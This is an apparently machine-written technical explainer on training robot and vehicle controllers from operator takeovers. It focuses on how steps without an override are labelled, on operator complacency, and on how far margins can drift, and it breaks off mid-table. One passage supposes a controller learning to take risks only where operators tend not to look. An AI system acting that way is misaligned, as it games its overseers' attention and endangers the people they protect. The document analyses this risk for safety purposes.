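# Learned controllers that treat absent operator overrides as approval

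## What an override record shows and what it leaves out

Learning from interventions is a family of methods for training robots and automated vehicles. An operator watches the machine carry out its task and takes control when it does something wrong. Engineers log each moment, including who was in control, and later retrain the machine on the log.

Operators usually do nothing when they could override the machine. Many training methods count this as evidence that the machine was behaving acceptably, but an operator may also do nothing because they trust the machine too much or are looking at a phone. Engineers who cannot distinguish these cases may train the machine to run closer to danger than an attentive operator would allow.

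A *controller* is the part of a machine that selects its next action, and a *policy* is the learned rule it uses to do so, such as how far to turn the wheel given the current speed and camera image. An *override* (also called an "intervention" or "takeover") is an operator's act of stopping the controller or taking control from it. A *silent step* is a moment in the record when the controller acted and the operator did not override it. People who work on automated vehicles speak of *disengagements*, a slightly broader term. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of why automated driving stops, found that the automation starts some disengagements itself, for instance when its driver-monitoring system detects a complacent driver. Counting overrides from a disengagement log therefore requires first picking out the disengagements that a human started.

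### Why copying an expert fails

Behavioural cloning is the obvious way to get a policy. It involves recording an expert doing the task and fitting a model that reproduces the expert's action in each recorded situation, and it works until the machine makes a mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a copied policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert also visited. If it always stayed in them, it would make an average of Tε mistakes over T steps. But the first mistake can carry the machine into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where the training data gives no guidance, and in the worst case the policy is then wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake has a probability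 of at most ε at each of T steps and leads to at most T mistakes in total, so the expected total is at most T²ε. For a vehicle that makes two decisions a second for fifty seconds, with ε at one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if it stays in familiar situations and could be as high as 10 if it doesn't.

One test showed this drift in a controller trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the data had no examples of standing right next to one, and the copied controller often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help, because they contained the same early jumps.

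Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it got into. DAgger adds those answers to the data, retrains the policy on everything so far, and repeats the process. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, each round added about one lap of driving. By the fifteenth round the kart no longer fell off the track, while a policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations did not improve with extra laps.

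DAgger's bound grows with T instead of T² if the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps. The bound is uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Quick recovery keeps u small, but if some mistakes can't be undone, u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again. Mistakes are harder to undo close to an obstacle, which is one reason to care about the *margin*: the distance, time or other reserve that the controller keeps from a harmful outcome.

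### From constant labelling to takeovers

DAgger needs an expert's answer for every situation the learner visits. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that a planning program can keep supplying these answers, but a person in a car has trouble doing so. In the simplest form of DAgger, the person's steering never reaches the wheels, so they can't feel the car respond, which people rely on to steer. Other versions use a weighted random choice at every time step to decide whether the human or the policy has control, which feels to the human like lag in the steering. People who feel lag over-correct, so the labels get worse. These versions also put a half-trained policy partly in control of a real vehicle.

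Kelly and colleagues therefore let the human decide when to take control and when to give it back, an approach called *human-gated learning* (in *robot-gated learning*, the machine decides when to ask for help). In their algorithm, the policy drives until the expert judges that the car has left a set of safe situations, called the permitted set. The expert then steers the car back to safety without interruption, and only the expert's actions during that recovery go into the training data.

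Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a car weaving between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Every policy began with 10,000 expert labels and then had five more rounds of training, most of which used 2,000 labels. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the sample from the real car is too small for strong statistical conclusions.

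The rule for taking over, as written, depends only on whether the car is inside the permitted set and has no term for whether the human is looking. A footnote includes a partial concession that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a policy trained only on the expert's recoveries might copy them perfectly and still need rescuing, since nothing in its training rewards staying out of trouble. They proposed using the rest of the record as well, assuming that whatever the machine did while the expert left it in control was "good enough" and that the expert takes over as soon as it isn't. They left trust, and the operator's internal state generally, to future work. But *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on automating interventions for robots,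 describes the deployment system Sirius as treating takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot.

### A pass by a parked van

In the invented record below, an automated delivery vehicle approaches a van parked at the right-hand edge of the road. An operator on board can grab the wheel. The margin is the sideways gap between the vehicle and a line running along the van's nearer side.

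| Time (s) | Margin (m) | Action | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.2 | policy holds course | no |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | policy eases right | no |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | policy eases right | no |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | policy eases right | no |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | policy holds course | no |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | operator steers left | yes |
| 3.0 | 0.8 | operator steers left | yes |
| 3.5 | 1.1 | policy holds course | no |

Six of the eight rows are silent steps. The human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues would drop them and train only on the rows at 2.5 and 3.0 seconds. A method that counts silence as approval needs a rule for the row at 2.0 seconds, where the vehicle is half a metre from the line of the van and the operator has not moved.

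The operator may have approved of the half-metre margin at this speed, or she may have disliked it but thought an override not worth the trouble, since taking the wheel jolts the load and loses time. Spencer and colleagues allow for something close to this, because their "good enough" region includes actions that the expert would not have chosen. An engineer can therefore learn from that region what the operator tolerates, but not what margin she would keep herself.

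She may also have expected the vehicle to straighten up on its own, or seen the problem and been slow to act. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised a simulated car in traffic. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes the expert watched a mistake develop and may have been waiting to see whether the car would recover. In some cases the expert took over too late to prevent the crash. If the operator in the table needed a second to react, she already objected at the 1.5-second row, and the row at 2.0 seconds shows a policy she had already judged unacceptable.

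Or she was not watching at all until something caught her eye at 2.4 seconds.

Only the first of these five is approval, but all five produce the same "no" in the last column. Two quantities help to separate them. The *attention rate* is the share of occasions on which the operator is watching well enough to be able to override. The *intervention threshold* is how bad the behaviour must become before an operator who is watching overrides it. Zhu and colleagues combine the two in their model, where the expert overrides once the errors within a recent window add up to more than a threshold, and a distracted expert has a higher threshold. This is convenient for training, but it hides a difference that matters to someone checking a safety record. A tolerant operator who is watching will still act when the gap gets small enough, while an operator who is looking elsewhere may not act at any gap.

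Even an attentive operator's silence may reveal little about how good the robot's action was at that moment. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They scored each of the robot's actions against the best action available, using a separately trained reference model. The scores were nearly identical at the steps where people intervened and the steps where they did not. People intervened when, over the preceding steps, the robot had stopped making progress or had been losing ground.

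This small study involved robot manipulation rather than vehicles. If people supervising vehicles behave similarly, an operator who cares mainly about progress would have no reason to step in when a vehicle passes the van at full speed with 40 centimetres to spare, as long as it does not look about to crash.

### Complacency and the suspected sequence

The case where the operator isn't watching is usually called *complacency*. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a human monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. Researchers dispute the third element. Some infer complacency only where the operator has missed an error. Merritt and colleagues note that this is somewhat circular, since it defines the condition partly by its supposed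 result. The alternative is to compare how often the operator looks with how often she ought to.

Complacency here means monitoring automation less closely than its actual reliability warrants, usually after a period of good performance. This definition suits override records better than one that requires a collision, because an operator can neglect a controller for months without a collision while the record fills with steps that have no override. The definition refers to actual reliability because looking away from a very reliable machine can be a sensible use of attention.

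The worry about retraining on override records is that complacency feeds on itself, in this order:

1. The controller performs well for a long stretch.
2. The operator, with little to correct, monitors it less.
3. Overrides become rarer, because a person who is not looking cannot object.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on the record and label the extra silent steps acceptable.
5. The new policy keeps narrower margins. As long as it hits nothing, this too passes for good performance, and the operator relaxes further.

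This is a hypothesis, and any of its links could fail.

Whether good performance leads to less monitoring depends on what else the operator has to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A safety driver whose only job is to watch the road may be less prone to it than a remote operator who also answers calls. It is also unclear whether good performance is what causes operators to monitor less. In *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers using an automated system, those who understood the automation better and had more faith in it seemed more content to leave it unmonitored, and they intervened less. Understanding distinguished frequent from infrequent interveners better than the system's reliability did. Zhu and colleagues expected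 supervisors to trust a policy more as it improves and built this assumption into their procedure by raising the target threshold on a schedule, so their results cannot confirm it.

Less monitoring produces fewer overrides, almost as a matter of logic, but so does a better policy, which is what engineers hope for. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), treats independence from human assistance as one measure of a robot's autonomy, but warns that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A falling override count is equally consistent with a vehicle that has learned to give vans more room and with one that has learned nothing while its operator has stopped looking.

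The fourth link is a design choice. An engineer can partly break it by discarding silent steps, as Kelly and colleagues did, but if operators take over late, the controller still learns late rescues from the remaining data. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path and that an expert corrects just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

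The fifth link depends on something besides the labels. If the operator is silent at both 1.2 metres and 0.5 metres, both steps get the same label, so the labels alone don't favour the closer pass. A reward for speed or a shorter line past the van could favour it, and in that case overrides were what kept the policy from passing closer. A pass at 20 centimetres is also alarming in a way that one at 80 is not, and may make the operator look up, which would limit the drift.

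## Choosing a label for steps without an override

An engineer who retrains a policy on override data has to decide how to treat steps without an override, such as the row at 2.0 seconds in the van record, just before the operator takes the wheel. Published methods leave such a step out, mark it as good enough, train the policy to copy the machine's action, give the step a reward of zero, or score it by how the task turned out. A few estimate the operator's preferred margin from the takeovers alone.

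The choice of label matters most when the operator was not watching. Suppose nothing had drawn her attention at 2.4 seconds and the vehicle had passed the van with 30 centimetres to spare. The record of this unwatched pass would contain no override.

### Leaving silent steps out

HG-DAgger, the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues, would not train the policy on the unwatched pass, since it uses only what the expert did while in control. Inattention can still affect the method because it also learns a safety threshold from the moments when the expert takes over.

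The policy is an ensemble of several neural networks that learn the same task, each proposing a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in situations the training data covers well and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues compute the variance of each output across the networks and combine the variances into one number, the *doubt*. The program logs the doubt whenever the expert takes over. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of that log, because those takeovers interrupted the policies most similar to the final one.

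To check the threshold, they started a trained policy in simulated situations on either side of it. Per kilometre, the car collided about 0.6 times and left the road equally often when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12 road departures when it started above. They suggest a future system could use the threshold to decide when to hand over to a more cautious controller.

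When an operator takes over late, the system is further into unfamiliar territory, where the doubt is probably higher, so the threshold rises. In one map of the road, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe. The last quarter of the log also comes from an operator who has just watched the policy improve, when complacency is most likely.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also keep silent steps out of the training loss, but they draw extra training data from each takeover. Their program predicts the machine's path and shows it to the operator. If she takes over, the program treats her action as preferable to the machine's at each of the next L predicted positions as well. A takeover at 0.4 metres from the van would add imagined situations at 0.3 and 0.2 metres, each with a preference for steering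 left. A larger L covers more of the dangerous situations but makes the labels less reliable, since the right steering at 0.4 metres may be wrong at 0.1. The display could help an operator notice trouble early if she is looking at it.

### Calling silent steps good enough

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, divides each training run into three data sets. The good-enough set contains the machine's steps up to some point before a takeover, or the whole run if there was no takeover. The bad set contains the last stretch before the takeover and, optionally, the first part of the recovery. The intervention set contains every step the expert controlled. A step early in the recovery can belong to both the bad set and the intervention set, because the expert may be acting as well as possible in a situation the machine should never have reached.

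The policy is a score function Q(s, a), which assigns a cost to each action a in situation s, and the machine takes the action with the lowest cost. The data sets place three constraints on the scores, using a threshold B:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for every step in the good-enough set.
- Q(s, a) > B for every step in the bad set.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every alternative action a′, where a is what the expert did during a takeover.

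B only fixes the scale, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. Training penalises each violation by its size. A good-enough step adds max(0, Q − B) to the loss, and a bad step adds max(0, B − Q). An intervention step adds max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), summed over the alternatives a′ and multiplied by a weight λ, which they set to one. A score function equal to B everywhere makes every term zero, even though it doesn't distinguish between actions. Requiring scores to be on the correct side of B by a fixed margin would rule that out.

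A step without an override incurs no penalty if its score is at or below B, so the lack of an override sets an upper limit on an action's score but does not rank accepted actions against each other.

The label on the row at 2.0 seconds depends on how far back the bad set reaches. Spencer and colleagues included the last 15 steps before a takeover, or about three metres of travel, because their car planned 15 steps ahead. If an engineer chose one second for the delivery vehicle, the rows at 1.5 and 2.0 seconds would be labelled bad and the earlier ones good enough. The unwatched pass has no takeover to count back from, so every row is labelled good enough, including those at 30 centimetres.

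After each round, the program adds the new data to the old and finds the parameters with the lowest total loss so far. Let ε be the average loss of the best single set of parameters, chosen with hindsight after N rounds. Let γ be the average *regret*, or how much worse the policies actually used did than that best set. At least one of the N policies is then guaranteed to have an expected loss of at most ε + γ in the situations its own actions lead to. This is because the best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average one, and the average loss is at most ε + γ by the definition of regret. With a suitable convex loss, γ shrinks towards zero as N grows. A similar guarantee holds with only the good-enough and bad labels, so an operator who can stop the machine but not steer it could still train it.

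But the loss in this guarantee depends entirely on what the operator did. If the operator never takes over, a policy can have zero loss however close it drives. The guarantee is useful only if the operator takes over as soon as the policy stops being good enough. A reviewer of the 2020 conference version by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues thought real people would probably not do this, because they are inconsistent and cannot pay constant attention, and cited crashes of supervised self-driving cars.

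The same reviewer pointed out that people judge a learner by its current ability, so behaviour they accept early in training may look bad to them later. This works against complacency, since the operator becomes stricter as the machine improves, but Expert Intervention Learning keeps the lenient early labels in its data.

### What silence added on a small car

Spencer and colleagues object to training on takeovers alone, using the example of a machine that chooses left or right at two junctions. Going left at the first junction leads to the second, where the expert always takes over and goes left. A policy that goes left at both junctions matches the expert perfectly, so HG-DAgger does not penalise it, even though every run ends in a takeover. Going right at the first junction would avoid this. Expert Intervention Learning teaches the machine to go right by labelling the first left turn as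 bad. That label comes from a takeover, so the example supports penalising the steps that lead to a takeover more than it supports treating the absence of an override as approval.

Another test of the methods used a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to make a sharp right turn. The policy chose among 64 short planned paths using a weighted sum of a few features, including curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance from a reference path. The table lists the drivers in order, from the one that kept furthest from obstacles to the one that came closest. Its distance and jerkiness columns describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps. Jerkiness is the total change in steering angle. The last two columns give the number of steps each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions.

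| Driver | Mean distance from obstacles (m) | Jerkiness | All steps | Steps under expert control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.0114 | – | – |
| HG-DAgger | 0.437 | 0.0217 | 560 | 223 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 0.396 | 0.0135 | 1,120 | 311 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.341 | 0.0090 | over 1,680 | over 1,680 |

HG-DAgger needed less data but learned to weave, because most of its data consisted of abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning also used the smooth stretches between takeovers, which it labelled good enough, and drove more like the human. When a machine usually performs well, most steps have no override, and discarding them leaves only emergencies in the sample.

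With Expert Intervention Learning, the car kept an average of 0.396 metres from obstacles, against 0.675 for the human. Most of this gap must have a cause other than learning from silence, because two methods that don't learn from silence also kept less distance than the human. HG-DAgger ignores silent steps and kept only 0.437 metres. Behavioural cloning had no silent steps, since the human drove throughout, but its policy came closest to obstacles and never learned to avoid collisions. One possible cause is the reference path. Every learned policy took its distance from that path into account, and the path could include sharp turns or pass through obstacles.

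The two methods that learn from interventions therefore differ by four centimetres. Spencer and colleagues report no spread for these figures, so the difference could be due to chance. They also told the expert to take over for collisions and jerky driving, which gave the expert no reason to object to a smooth pass merely because it was close.

### Copying the machine's own actions

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had a different reason for keeping steps without an override. They used simulated robot arms that had to thread a rod through a hole or put a pod into a coffee machine. Remote operators watched a video stream in a web browser. To take over, they held down a button on a phone and moved the phone to steer the arm.

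Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy retrained without its own past actions can change greatly between rounds and start making mistakes in situations where nobody has yet corrected it. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, therefore trains the policy to reproduce both the machine's actions at steps without an override and the human's actions during takeovers. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it keeps reaching the situations for which takeover data exists.

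The program keeps silent steps and takeover steps in separate pools and draws the same number from each for every training batch. If the silent pool is nine times as large, each takeover step counts nine times as much as a silent step. In the van record, which has six silent rows and two takeover rows, each takeover row counts three times as much as a silent row.

A policy that only copied its own unwatched pass at 30 centimetres would keep passing at 30 centimetres, no closer. Copying does harm when the record also contains takeovers in the same situation. Suppose the pools hold 900 silent steps and 100 takeover steps, and that 50 of these 1,000 steps show the vehicle half a metre from a van. In 5 of them, an attentive operator steered 10 degrees left. In the other 45, the operator was on the phone and the vehicle held its course. With nine times the weight, the 5 corrections balance the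 45 copies, and a policy fitted by squared error steers 5 degrees left. Had the operator corrected all 50, the policy would have learned to steer the full 10 degrees.

Like Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius, a deployment system that treats takeovers partly as evidence of trust, imitates steps without an override and gives them a chosen weight. Cai and colleagues list both methods among those that do not use the robot's own data. This is wrong for Intervention Weighted Regression, because that data makes up half of every batch.

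### Penalising takeovers

A controller that copies takeovers learns poor behavior if the operator drives badly or always brakes at the last moment. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, and base the reward on when takeovers happen. The step just before a takeover gets −1, and other steps without a takeover get 0.

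In the van record, the row at 2.0 seconds gets a reward of −1. The earlier rows get 0, but their values are still negative, because the learning algorithm calculates a step's value from the rewards that follow it as well as its own. If each step of delay reduces a later reward by a tenth, the row at 1.5 seconds has a value of −0.9 and the row at 1.0 seconds a value of −0.81. An engineer therefore doesn't have to decide how far back the bad behaviour began.

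Every step of an unwatched close pass is labelled zero. If the operator watches only half of the close passes, the average penalty for one is about half as large. It still favours giving the van more room, but it may no longer outweigh a reward for speed if an engineer adds one. If nobody ever takes over, every policy earns a total of zero from these labels.

The best policy under this reward is one that operators rarely override. A controller could achieve that by behaving well, but it could also do so by taking risks where operators tend not to look. For example, if a vehicle's operator usually checks her messages on straight roads, the vehicle could learn to be careful only at junctions.

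Luo and colleagues simulated experts who judge an action by its estimated long-term value. The expert takes over with probability β if the value of her own action exceeds that of the machine's by more than δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. β is typically set close to one, such as 0.95. The parameter δ is an intervention threshold, but β only partly resembles an attention rate, because lowering it makes the expert miss more bad behaviour and also interrupt good behaviour more often, which a distracted person does not do.

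Their guarantee requires β to be above one half. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible one by at most δε/(1 − γ) more than the better of two reference policies does, these being the expert's own policy and the one behind her judgements. Here ε measures how often the learned policy departs from them, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.2, a threshold δ of 0.1 adds 2 to the permitted shortfall, and a threshold of 0.2 adds 4. The highest possible total is 100 if each step can earn at most 1. The added shortfall is proportional to δ, so a more tolerant operator weakens the guarantee, but β does not appear in the formula.

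In simulation, the timing of takeovers usually mattered. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, a simulated hand turning a pen averaged 78 when takeovers depended on the quality of the machine's action and 35 when they came at random. A hopping robot averaged 109 and 91 under the same two conditions, so the method did well on that task even with uninformative timing. When large differences from the expert's action triggered takeovers, HG-DAgger averaged 54 on the pen task and 49 on the hopping task. With a human supervising a real arm, the method reached 100% success in 20 minutes at fitting a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance.

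In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) object to copying the machine's actions from steps without an override, because those actions are unreliable and small errors may compound. They consider the actions compatible with what the human wants, but use them only to carry value back from later steps. During a takeover, the human's action gets a value of +1 and the machine's rejected action gets −1. A step without an override gets the slightly discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

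The row at 2.0 seconds therefore gets a value close to +1, even though it led straight to a takeover, because the best action in the next situation is the operator's swerve, worth +1. As written, the method penalises the action that the operator overrode but not the steps leading up to it. The method trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled one within 15 minutes each, on tasks such as following a person and stopping when someone stepped in front.

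### Scoring a step by how the task turned out

A more recent training method does not treat the lack of an override as a judgement by the operator. The company Physical Intelligence developed it for a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained this model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. An expert supervises some of the practice runs and can step in, while other runs have no supervisor.

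Each run gets a label for success or failure. Every step before the end earns −1, and a failed run ends with a large additional penalty. A second model, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful run is minus the number of steps remaining. The program then calculates each action's *advantage* by adding the rewards over the next few steps to the value predicted at the end of them and subtracting the value predicted at the start. If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both kinds of example, and engineers then run it with the positive text as input.

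Human corrections are an exception, and Amin and colleagues mark all of them as positive. They call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They also say that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

The recipe worked well for tasks such as diverse laundry and espresso, where it more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. If an operator stops watching, the rule for labelling steps without an override stays the same, and a failure that she would have prevented is recorded as a failure. This is tolerable when the failure is a badly folded shirt. It is harder to accept for a vehicle, because the record would not show that it was driving too close until it hit something.

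The reward also contains no term for margin, and it favours speed. Suppose the recipe were applied to the delivery vehicle, and the value function predicted 40 more steps at 1.0 seconds. Four steps later, it predicts 35 more if the vehicle has cut in close to the van and 37 if it has swung wide. The close pass then has an advantage of −4 − 35 + 40 = +1, and the wide pass has an advantage of −4 − 37 + 40 = −1. With a threshold of zero, the close pass is labelled positive and the wide one negative, whether or not anyone was watching.

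This kind of label can miss danger when the operator is attentive. If she rescues the vehicle, the delivery succeeds, and the engineers record the run as a success, the steps that led up to the rescue are credited with that success too. The value function then predicts how the task goes with an operator ready to intervene, which is too optimistic for a vehicle without one.

### Estimating the margin from takeovers

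An engineer who mainly cares about the margin can try to estimate it directly. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assumed that a supervisor pictures a region around each obstacle and takes over when a robot enters it. They wanted robots to stay out of that region so that supervisors would not waste attention on robots that were about to turn away anyway.

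The program uses a model of how sharply the robot can turn to compute, for any position and heading, how close the robot would come to the obstacle if it steered away as well as it could. The supervisor may think the robot turns less sharply than it can, so the program tries a range of turning abilities. For each one, it computes this closest approach at every point where the supervisor took over. The mean of those values, μ, is the estimated margin, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how much the supervisor varies. The program keeps the turning ability that makes the recorded takeovers most likely, and it does not use steps without an override in this calculation.

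In the experiment, participants first marked where they would take over as a simulated robot approached an obstacle. They then supervised teams of robots that failed to detect 20% of the obstacles they approached. Participants made an average of 12.5 unnecessary interventions per trial when the margins were based only on the robots' true turning ability, and 7.3 when the margins were fitted to the participants' own takeovers. The average was 4.7 with a generic controller that treated every obstacle as twice its real size, but the difference from the fitted margins was not statistically significant.

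A takeover that never happens does not change this estimate, but a late one distorts it. Suppose an operator takes over at margins of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 metres, so that μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.06. On two further occasions she looks up late and takes over at 0.4 and 0.3 metres. The mean drops to 0.67, and a controller that uses the mean will pass closer. However, σ rises to 0.21. McPherson and colleagues mention setting the margin at μ + 2σ to avoid over 97% of the takeover points, which in this example would increase the margin from 0.93 to 1.10 metres. Erratic lateness would therefore make the controller more cautious, but consistent lateness would make it less cautious, because the mean would fall without any increase in spread.

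McPherson and colleagues also describe a safeguard against that case. Their estimate can exclude any margin too small for the real robot to avoid a collision, assuming that no supervisor wants a collision. In the experiment, they excluded participants whose fitted margins broke this rule. This minimum margin depends on the robot's physics, so missing overrides cannot lower it, and an engineer could combine it with any of the other rules.

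### What a particular trainer means by silence

People mean different things when they give no feedback. *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2016), cited by Spencer and colleagues, presents a method for trainers who can signal approval or disapproval. The method learns whether a particular trainer leans towards praise or criticism and uses that to interpret what it means when the trainer does nothing.

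The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on how that trainer gives feedback. In a hypothetical example, half of a machine's actions are right. One trainer praises 80% of the right actions and criticises 10% of the wrong ones, so she is silent after 20% of the right actions and 90% of the wrong ones. If she is silent after an action, the probability that it was right is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Another trainer praises 10% of the right actions and criticises 80% of the wrong ones. If he is silent, the probability is 82%.

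An operator who can only override is like the second trainer, except that she can't give praise. If half of the controller's actions are right, and she overrides 80% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, an action she lets pass has an 83% chance of being right. If she is distracted and overrides only 10% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the original 50%. MILE, a later method, models the operator's decision to intervene as part of learning from overrides.

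The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | Label for a silent step | If the operator stops watching |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, as Kelly and colleagues do | None | The policy gets fewer corrections, and late takeovers can loosen the safety threshold |
| Call it good enough, as Spencer and colleagues do | Cost at or below B, unless a takeover follows soon after | Close passes get the same label as wide ones |
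| Copy it, as Mandlekar and colleagues do | The machine's own action | Copies of uncorrected actions dilute the corrections |
| Penalise takeovers, as Luo and colleagues do | Reward of 0, or −1 just before a takeover | The average penalty for a close pass shrinks, and with no takeovers at all every policy scores the same |
| Score it by the outcome, as Amin and colleagues do | Positive or negative, depending on progress towards success | The rule stays the same, but a close pass that saves time can count as positive, and danger shows up only through failures |
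| Fit the margin to takeovers, as McPherson and colleagues do | None | Missed takeovers leave no trace, while late ones lower the average margin |
| Interpret it for each trainer, as Loftin and colleagues do | Approval or disapproval, depending on the trainer's habits | Habits learned while she was attentive make her silence look like approval |

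## Calculating how far the margin moves when operators watch less

Suppose the delivery vehicle passes parked vans every day, and its engineers want to know whether half a metre is an acceptable gap. Each pass at that distance without an override is some evidence that it is. One calculation shows how much evidence, and a second shows where a controller settles if it keeps moving closer until operators object. Both use illustrative numbers and take the attention rate as given, although estimating it from real data is itself a problem.

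### How much a silent pass is worth

Arguing for a claim from a lack of evidence against it has a bad reputation. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* notes that people often call this a fallacy, yet they commonly take an unflattering claim to be true when its target fails to deny it. The inference is reasonable when silence would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this:

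new odds = old odds × P(silent if acceptable) / P(silent if unacceptable)

Suppose an operator who is watching overrides 95% of unacceptable passes and no acceptable ones. She is then silent after every acceptable pass and 5% of unacceptable ones, so one silent pass multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 1/0.05, or 20. Three silent passes at half a metre multiply the odds by 8,000. A learner that began with even odds would then assign a 99.99% probability to that margin being acceptable.

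If she watches only a share *a* of passes, she overrides an unacceptable one with probability 0.95*a*, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.95*a*). At an attention rate of 0.3, the factor is about 1.4 for one silent pass and 2.7 for three, so three silent passes raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Reaching the factor of 20 that the learner assigned to the first silent pass would take nine. A rule that labels every silent step good enough is more extreme still, since it in effect treats one silence as conclusive.

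Unlike silence, an override is equally strong evidence at any attention rate. If the watching operator also overrides 10% of acceptable passes, an override multiplies the odds of "unacceptable" by 0.95*a*/0.10*a*, or 9.5. The attention rate *a* cancels because the operator can override only while watching. These extra overrides hardly change the factor for a silent pass, which falls from 20 to 18 with constant watching and stays near 1.4 at an attention rate of 0.3.

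Some allowance for needless overrides is probably realistic. When Teegavarapu and colleagues compared each human correction with the robot action it replaced, the human's action was better in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. An operator can be right to take over and still correct the robot badly, so these figures don't measure the share of needless overrides, but they make it hard to believe the share is zero.

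### When the operator is inattentive for a whole shift

The factor of 2.7 for three passes assumes that the operator's attention on one pass is independent of her attention on the next. Real inattention probably comes in stretches. In the extreme case, she watches every pass on 30% of her shifts and none on the other 70%. The probability that she is silent on *n* unacceptable passes in one shift is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05ⁿ, and the factor is one divided by that. It is 1.40 after one pass and 1.43 after two, which is already close to its upper limit of 1/0.7.

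After a few silent passes, the remaining doubt is almost entirely about whether anyone was watching, and more silence from the same shift cannot resolve it. An engineer who starts from even odds never gets past 59% on the evidence of one shift. New shifts help if attention on one is independent of attention on another. Nine silent shifts multiply the odds by about 25, and it hardly matters whether each contains five passes or five hundred.

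Engineers who test safety-critical software have a similar problem. A program that fails once in a thousand uses has only about a 1% chance of passing 4,602 independent tests in a row, so a clean run is strong evidence that the program fails less often than that. The evidence is much weaker if the tests resemble each other. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about independence in the calculation and derives conservative bounds on the failure probability. An engineer with override data could include doubt about operators' attention in the same way.

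Some learning programs already multiply evidence in this way. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had people judge a Pac-Man player's moves as correct or bad, and assumed that each judgement was right with probability 0.7. Each approval of a move multiplies the odds that the move is good by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and three approvals multiply them by about 12.7. This calculation treats the judgements as independent, which the researchers acknowledge in a footnote is an approximation, because a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

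### Where the margin comes to rest

Now suppose that a reward for speed pushes the controller towards closer passes and that only overrides hold it back. It narrows the margin until operators override 5% of passes. An operator who is watching overrides a pass at margin *m*, in metres, with probability

p(m) = 1 / (1 + exp((m − 1.0) / 0.1))

She overrides half of all passes at 1.0 metre, 12% at 1.2 metres and 88% at 0.8 metres. The share of passes with an override in the record is *a* × p(m), since she has to be watching first. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives

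m = 1.0 + 0.1 × ln(20a − 1)

| Attention rate | Resting margin (m) | Overrides in the record | Overrides if she watched every pass |
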